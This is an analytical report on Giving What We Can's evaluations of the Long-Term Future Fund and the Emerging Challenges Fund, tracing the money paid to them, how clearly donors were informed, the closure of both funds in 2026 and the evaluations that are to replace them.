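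GWWC's published findings on the AI funds do not describe a comparable check of a cost-effectiveness calculation. GWWC had less to check because neither fund routinely made such calculations. Founders Pledge also had several grantees that GiveWell later funded. Townsend's closest equivalent for the AI funds was the one older Longview grant whose forecasts he had checked.

A fund that writes down fewer estimates can still make as many errors. If an LTFF manager overrates a research proposal, the proposal becomes more likely to pass the fund's threshold, just as a project with an inflated estimate does in Jason's example. But an outsider can challenge a written estimate of 35% much more easily than a general impression that a project is promising, so GWWC's approach could penalise evaluators for putting numbers on their judgements. GWWC partly offset this by criticising the LTFF's thin records,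 though it still recommended the fund.

GWWC also treated staff changes differently. A departure was one of its two main reasons for rejecting Founders Pledge's fund, but its summary of the LTFF verdict doesn't mention that the LTFF's chair was leaving in 2023. Founders Pledge's fund depended more on one person, which may justify some of the difference.

The AI funds also benefited from having no established competitor, since in 2023 GWWC was choosing its first vetted evaluators for catastrophic risks. The same advantage might have helped funds in other areas. When GWWC turned down Movement Grants in 2023, it said it might have recommended the programme if the Animal Welfare Fund had not been available. Founders Pledge's health fund might also have passed if GiveWell had not existed.

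### Should donors have been told more clearly?

In December 2024, a forum user called huw compared GWWC's reports and noticed that GWWC seemed less confident in the AI funds than in its health and animal choices. Partly because of GWWC's messaging, huw had thought the LTFF was at least comparable to GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators. GWWC usually presented its recommendations for all three causes together, and huw thought donors could easily miss how much the evidence behind them varied.

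Townsend, who had written both AI fund reports and since left GWWC, replied in the comments on Whitfield and Hoeijmakers' post. He said GWWC tries to help donors do the most good by their own worldview, which can mean recommending something other than the most carefully vetted option. Someone very worried about AI, he said, would probably still want to give to the LTFF or the ECF, even if they thought GiveWell's evaluations were better. He also quoted GWWC's warning that its confidence varies between causes, but the example in that warning compares animal welfare with global health and doesn't mention catastrophic risks.

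huw then suggested a small label on GWWC's website beside higher-risk options, linking to an explanation, or some other signal of how strong each evaluation was. Townsend saw no easy fix and worried that warning labels could make the funds look worse than they were.

Others had been confused too. *Review of past grants*, a forum post from June 2024, criticised a $100,000 LTFF grant for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that people can switch off. The game had not appeared, and the post argued that donors expected analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's. The fund manager who had assessed the grant replied that for work on the long-term future, "Such analysis does not exist". He wrote that anyone who wanted it should give to global health charities instead, although he thought they would do far less good that way. These two threads show that some people misunderstood, but not how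 many donors did. They also show that someone inside the fund thought the comparison with GiveWell was badly wrong.

huw's objection therefore holds for how GWWC presented its recommendations, but it is a weaker reason to reject the recommendations themselves. A donor who has already decided to support AI safety has to choose among the options in that field, and GiveWell's better evidence on malaria nets doesn't help with that choice. A donor still choosing between causes does need to know that GWWC checked some evaluators much more thoroughly than others. GWWC could have said so without calling the AI funds risky, for example by stating beside each recommendation whether it had tested cost-effectiveness estimates or had mainly reviewed how the fund makes decisions.

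### Whether evaluation raises standards

Elliot Davies, another commenter, worried that health and animal evaluators would keep becoming more rigorous while those working on the long-term future did not. Whitfield answered that the project pressures evaluators in every cause to improve, because an evaluator that stops improving may lose its recommendation to a rival that improves.

Movement Grants is good evidence that this can work. Animal Charity Evaluators said it had made several changes after reflecting on the 2023 verdict. In 2024 Whitfield found that the programme had eased GWWC's earlier worry about neglected countries and had become better at choosing projects and sizing grants. Animal Charity Evaluators then agreed to score the scale of each project separately and to keep a summary of the main reasons for each grant. Some improvements were already planned in 2023, so GWWC can't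 take all the credit, but the changes closely matched its criticisms.

That pressure depends on GWWC repeating its evaluations. It re-evaluated Movement Grants after one year and GiveWell after two, but by the end of 2025 it had not re-evaluated either AI fund. Giving What We Can (2025) listed new evaluations of the LTFF, the ECF and the Animal Welfare Fund among its next priorities. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) shows that GWWC was still relying on its 2023 reports for all three.

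## How much money followed the verdicts, and what happened when both funds closed?

By July 2026, GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund had paid about $1.1 million to each fund based on the 2023 verdicts. Donors also gave to both funds directly. Some of this money, possibly most of it, would have reached them without the verdicts. By September 2026 both funds had announced that they were closing, and GWWC had not re-evaluated either.

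### From a verdict to a payment

GWWC created the Risks and Resilience Fund in November 2023, the month it published the verdicts. Until then it had only listed several top-rated funds per cause, and donors often weren't sure how to choose between them. GWWC makes that choice for donors who give to the pooled fund. It aims to pay out their gifts every quarter and divides the money according to its evaluations. It can also pay charities directly, but every payment listed on the fund's page went to the LTFF or the ECF.

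Each fund then decided when to grant the money it received. If someone gave $100 in December 2023, GWWC sent $50 to each fund in early 2024. The LTFF could spend its half as applications came in. The ECF usually made grants twice a year and expected its next round between June and August, so its half could take eight months to reach a charity.

The totals below come from the payments and balances that Giving What We Can publishes.

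| Year of payment | To the LTFF | To the ECF |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $148,607 and £41,345 | $148,607 and £42,911 |
| 2025 | $448,572, £120,560 and €38,806 | $448,572, £118,993 and €32,495 |
| 2026, to July | $128,295, £54,336 and €22,282 | $128,295, £54,336 and €28,593 |
| Total | $725,474, £216,240 and €61,088 | $725,474, £216,240 and €61,088 |

The two funds received exactly equal amounts over the whole period, roughly $1.08 million each at about $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro. In 2025 EA Funds merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism community, and this delayed GWWC's payments to the LTFF. The ECF received $325,156 in July 2025, but the LTFF did not receive the same amount until December.

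These payments mattered much more to the ECF. It received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025). GWWC's pooled fund sent it about $640,000 that year, which is around 40% of the total if Longview's figure includes the pooled money. That share was arguably large enough for GWWC to reconsider the equal split, as it had said it might, but it made no change.

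The LTFF was a much larger fund. EA Funds puts the LTFF's lifetime grants at just under $35 million, and GWWC's pooled fund supplied about 3% of that. The roughly $650,000 that the pooled fund sent in 2025 was only about 7% of what the LTFF granted in the year to March 2023.

### How much went to AI safety

The grant records allow only a rough estimate. For 2024, Giving What We Can lists ECF grants totalling about $1.29 million. Six European organisations working on the EU's AI Act received $733,000 (57%). The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government, received $150,000, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $150,000 for advice on both AI and biosecurity. Unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese received $50,000. Counting all of these as AI work would raise AI's share to 84%. The remaining $210,000 went to work on non-nuclear deterrence.

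The LTFF has no comparable breakdown, but its managers say it has focused mostly on AI risk in recent years. When GWWC made its first payment, the LTFF gave three recent grants as examples, two of them for AI safety. One paid $62,150 for tests of debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help people supervise them. The other paid $6,000 for a one-month review of research on how models learn from examples in a prompt.

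If the ECF's 2024 grants are typical and more than half of the LTFF's money went to AI, AI work received at least $1.15 million of the $2.15 million that GWWC's pooled fund paid out. The figure could be close to $2 million.

### How much the verdicts changed

Many donors used GWWC's website without needing its advice. EA Funds moved more than $10 million in 2025 across all its causes, mainly through GWWC's donation system, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. GWWC also handled donations to the ECF. A longtime LTFF supporter who had never read an evaluation could therefore appear in GWWC's totals.

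GWWC tries to separate the money it records from the money it causes people to give. It records over $80 million in donations a year, but *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, 2026) estimates that it produced $16 million in value for highly effective charities in 2025, at a cost of $2.3 million. The estimate covers GWWC's work in every cause, most of which is persuading people to pledge, so it would be a mistake to apply the same ratio to the AI funds.

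The estimate also could not reflect donors switching from one effective fund to a better one, which is the main change an evaluation is supposed to produce. Whitfield explained in reply to a comment that GWWC sorts recipients into only two groups, those it counts as effective and all others.

Without the evaluations, GWWC would probably have kept sending donors to both funds. It had been Longview's partner in the ECF since the fund's launch, and the LTFF was already its donors' favourite catastrophic-risk option. But the verdicts did narrow the list of recommendations. Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund would have qualified under the old rules because Longview ran it, as Giving What We Can's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* explains, but it lost that status because GWWC had not evaluated it.

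The verdicts therefore probably affected where existing donors gave more than how much they gave. The equal split may have moved some money away from the LTFF, because donors who would otherwise have chosen that fund sent half their gift to the ECF. The ECF's growth fits this explanation. It raised about $750,000 from 598 donors in its first year, and in 2025 it raised twice as much from more than three times as many people. But public concern about AI also grew in those years, and a few large gifts can change such totals a lot.

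The amounts were small compared with what the field received. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* roughly estimates that 30% of the $2 billion moved by effective giving organisations in 2025, or $600 million, went to catastrophic risks. The two funds received $1.3 million from GWWC's pooled fund that year, about 0.2% of the catastrophic-risk total. Most of the $600 million came from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Without Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, the total was around $100 million, and the pooled fund's share was a little over 1%.

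### Old verdicts, new money

*GWWC's 2025 charity recommendations* still listed both funds two years after the verdicts. About four-fifths of the pooled fund's payments came in 2025 and 2026, when the evaluations were more than a year old.

The gap matters more because the LTFF changed in at least one important way. EA Funds announced the fund's closure in August 2026, and Caleb Parikh, who led it, explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals and companies and for work close to politics, created legal or reputational risks for CEA. Over time, he wrote, he found himself shaping what he "was willing to consider" around what CEA could handle.

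Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable, but he didn't want to work that way. GWWC had seen the LTFF as more likely than the ECF to fund work that nobody else would, and unusual grants were a large part of that advantage. If GWWC had evaluated the fund again, it might have found that the LTFF was becoming less willing to make those grants, or that the effect was small, since Parikh says that most of what the LTFF funded caused no such difficulty.

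He gave several other reasons for closing, and stressed that the other managers might disagree with some of them. When the LTFF started in 2017, few others funded AI safety, but by 2026 other grantmakers had large programmes for research, policy and career changes. He also thought the field needed more grantmaking time less than it needed people who notice neglected ideas early and act on them, and that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop that skill. He and his colleagues also had other work that seemed more valuable.

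### What happened to the LTFF's last $3.7 million

The LTFF had been short of money in 2023 but closed with about $3.7 million. GWWC's pooled fund had sent it roughly $720,000 between December 2025 and July 2026, equal to about a fifth of that balance. We can't tell whose donations were left over, but the LTFF clearly had not needed all its recent income straight away.

The managers decided to distribute about $2.8 million themselves, to existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope. Much of this was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new donor platform started by Oliver Habryka, one of the managers. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow. If several funders want to support the same project, they share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The first round was expected to distribute $15–25 million, and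 Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that the round's grants have been decided.

This arrangement kept the decisions with people LTFF donors had chosen to trust, but it involved a conflict of interest. Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee, which would have come to at most $140,000. One commenter supported the plan but said a bigger concern than fees was that, in such a small field, many grants would go to friends and former colleagues of the people deciding. Sharing costs with large funders also makes it more likely that someone else would have paid for a project anyway.

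The other $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds' replacement for the LTFF, so some money from GWWC donors may have reached a fund that GWWC has not evaluated. In *Transformative AI Fund*, GWWC calls the gift "a positive signal" because the LTFF's managers could have granted the money themselves. This is only weak evidence, since the managers were leaving and wanted to avoid lowering their standards to spend the balance, and Parikh was going to advise the new fund.

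### The LTFF's replacement

The Transformative AI Fund makes early-stage grants, typically below $150,000, and takes applications at any time. It covers technical AI safety and AI governance, with a small share for subjects such as whether AI systems could be sentient. Unlike the LTFF, it funds work on pandemics and nuclear war only where AI is involved.

Its plans address GWWC's main criticisms of the LTFF, which were slow replies and sparse records. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and is hiring a second full-time grantmaker. It promises quick answers and quarterly reports with reasons for some of its grants. But it has not yet set a target for response times, and it asks donors to judge it by its reports, the first of which is due by the end of 2026.

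EA Funds and Parikh seem to disagree about what makes a good grantmaker. Parikh values people who spend most of their time on research or running organisations, while EA Funds hopes to repeat the success of its Animal Welfare Fund, which it attributes mainly to a full-time leader and team. GWWC will have little evidence on which approach works better until the new fund has made more grants. Parikh also wanted the fund to have a new name, because he thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

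### Why Longview closed the ECF

Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* gives a simpler explanation. Running a public fund across several causes takes sustained attention, and Longview thinks it is better at advising major donors. This is plausible, since the fund granted a little over $3.5 million in four years, while Longview as a whole moved about $30 million in 2025.

Longview stopped accepting new donations and set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for gifts already on their way through GWWC. It plans one last round of grants and a final report in late 2026. It referred donors who wanted to support similar work to GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund, noting that it had "not evaluated it in depth" and that the fund's past grants had included the ECF. That fund had been splitting its money equally between the ECF and the LTFF, so it would soon need new recipients.

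### Eight evaluators, one ready

GWWC wanted to complete several catastrophic-risk evaluations in 2026. It approached eight possible evaluators, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. GWWC had few evaluators to choose from. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* counts only nine public-facing evaluators and grantmakers across all causes with at least three full-time staff working on evaluation or grantmaking.

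The nuclear fund supports work such as war games, research on avoiding accidental escalation, and advice to policymakers. Its two managers, Carl Robichaud and Matthew Gentzel, also helped manage the ECF, so GWWC's earlier study of Longview may still be useful. GWWC aimed for a result by December 2026. As of 5 December, GWWC's *Best Charities* recommends no outside fund for catastrophic risks and gives no sign of a result.

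What happens to a donation to the Risks and Resilience Fund depends on when GWWC receives it:

- Gifts received before October 2026 go to the last grant rounds of the LTFF and the ECF.
- Gifts received from October onwards depend on the new evaluations. If the nuclear fund passes, it will probably get part of the money on the usual schedule. GWWC does not expect to give it everything, because nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risk.
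- GWWC will hold the rest until it finishes a wider set of evaluations in early 2027. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund, but the other candidates are not confirmed. GWWC expects to return to quarterly payments from the second quarter of 2027.

If none of the evaluators passes, Giving What We Can expects to choose recipients itself, in consultation with experts. That would be a large change, because it generally leaves the study of individual charities to others.

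A grant that helps start an organisation now could be worth more than the same grant later, if the writer Nan Ransohoff is right. Ransohoff, whom EA Funds cites, expects new fortunes from AI to bring in far more philanthropic money and argues that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether there are enough organisations to use it well. GWWC thinks a better-informed decision is worth the delay. The amount delayed is probably small. In March 2026 GWWC paid out about $200,000, probably most of what it had received in the last quarter of 2025, and holding a similar sum for a few months is unlikely to change the field much. Donors who don't want to wait can give directly to the Transformative AI Fund, the nuclear fund or Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund through GWWC's website, though GWWC recommends none of them.

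### "Vetted by our research team"

GWWC explained these plans clearly in its post about the closures, but some of its other pages gave a different impression. It ran a campaign for the Risks and Resilience Fund with Rational Animations, which makes animated videos. GWWC's *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity* told donors, under the heading "Vetted by our research team", that GWWC had vetted "the best giving options in this area". It also said the fund "automatically stays current" as GWWC updates its research.

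This wording was on the page in July 2026 and still there on 5 September, after the closures. It was partly true, because money given in September would still go to two funds that GWWC had evaluated. But those evaluations were almost three years old, and GWWC had never compared the two funds with every serious alternative. For gifts made from October, GWWC had no vetted recipient.

The fund's own page disclosed more about the problem but was inconsistent. In early November it carried a notice about the closures and the new evaluations, but further down it still included advice to give through "one of our three recommended funds", two of which were the LTFF and the ECF. In December, GWWC's list of recommendations still described the Risks and Resilience Fund as supporting AI alignment, although the only fund it might pass new donations to before the 2027 evaluations works on nuclear weapons.
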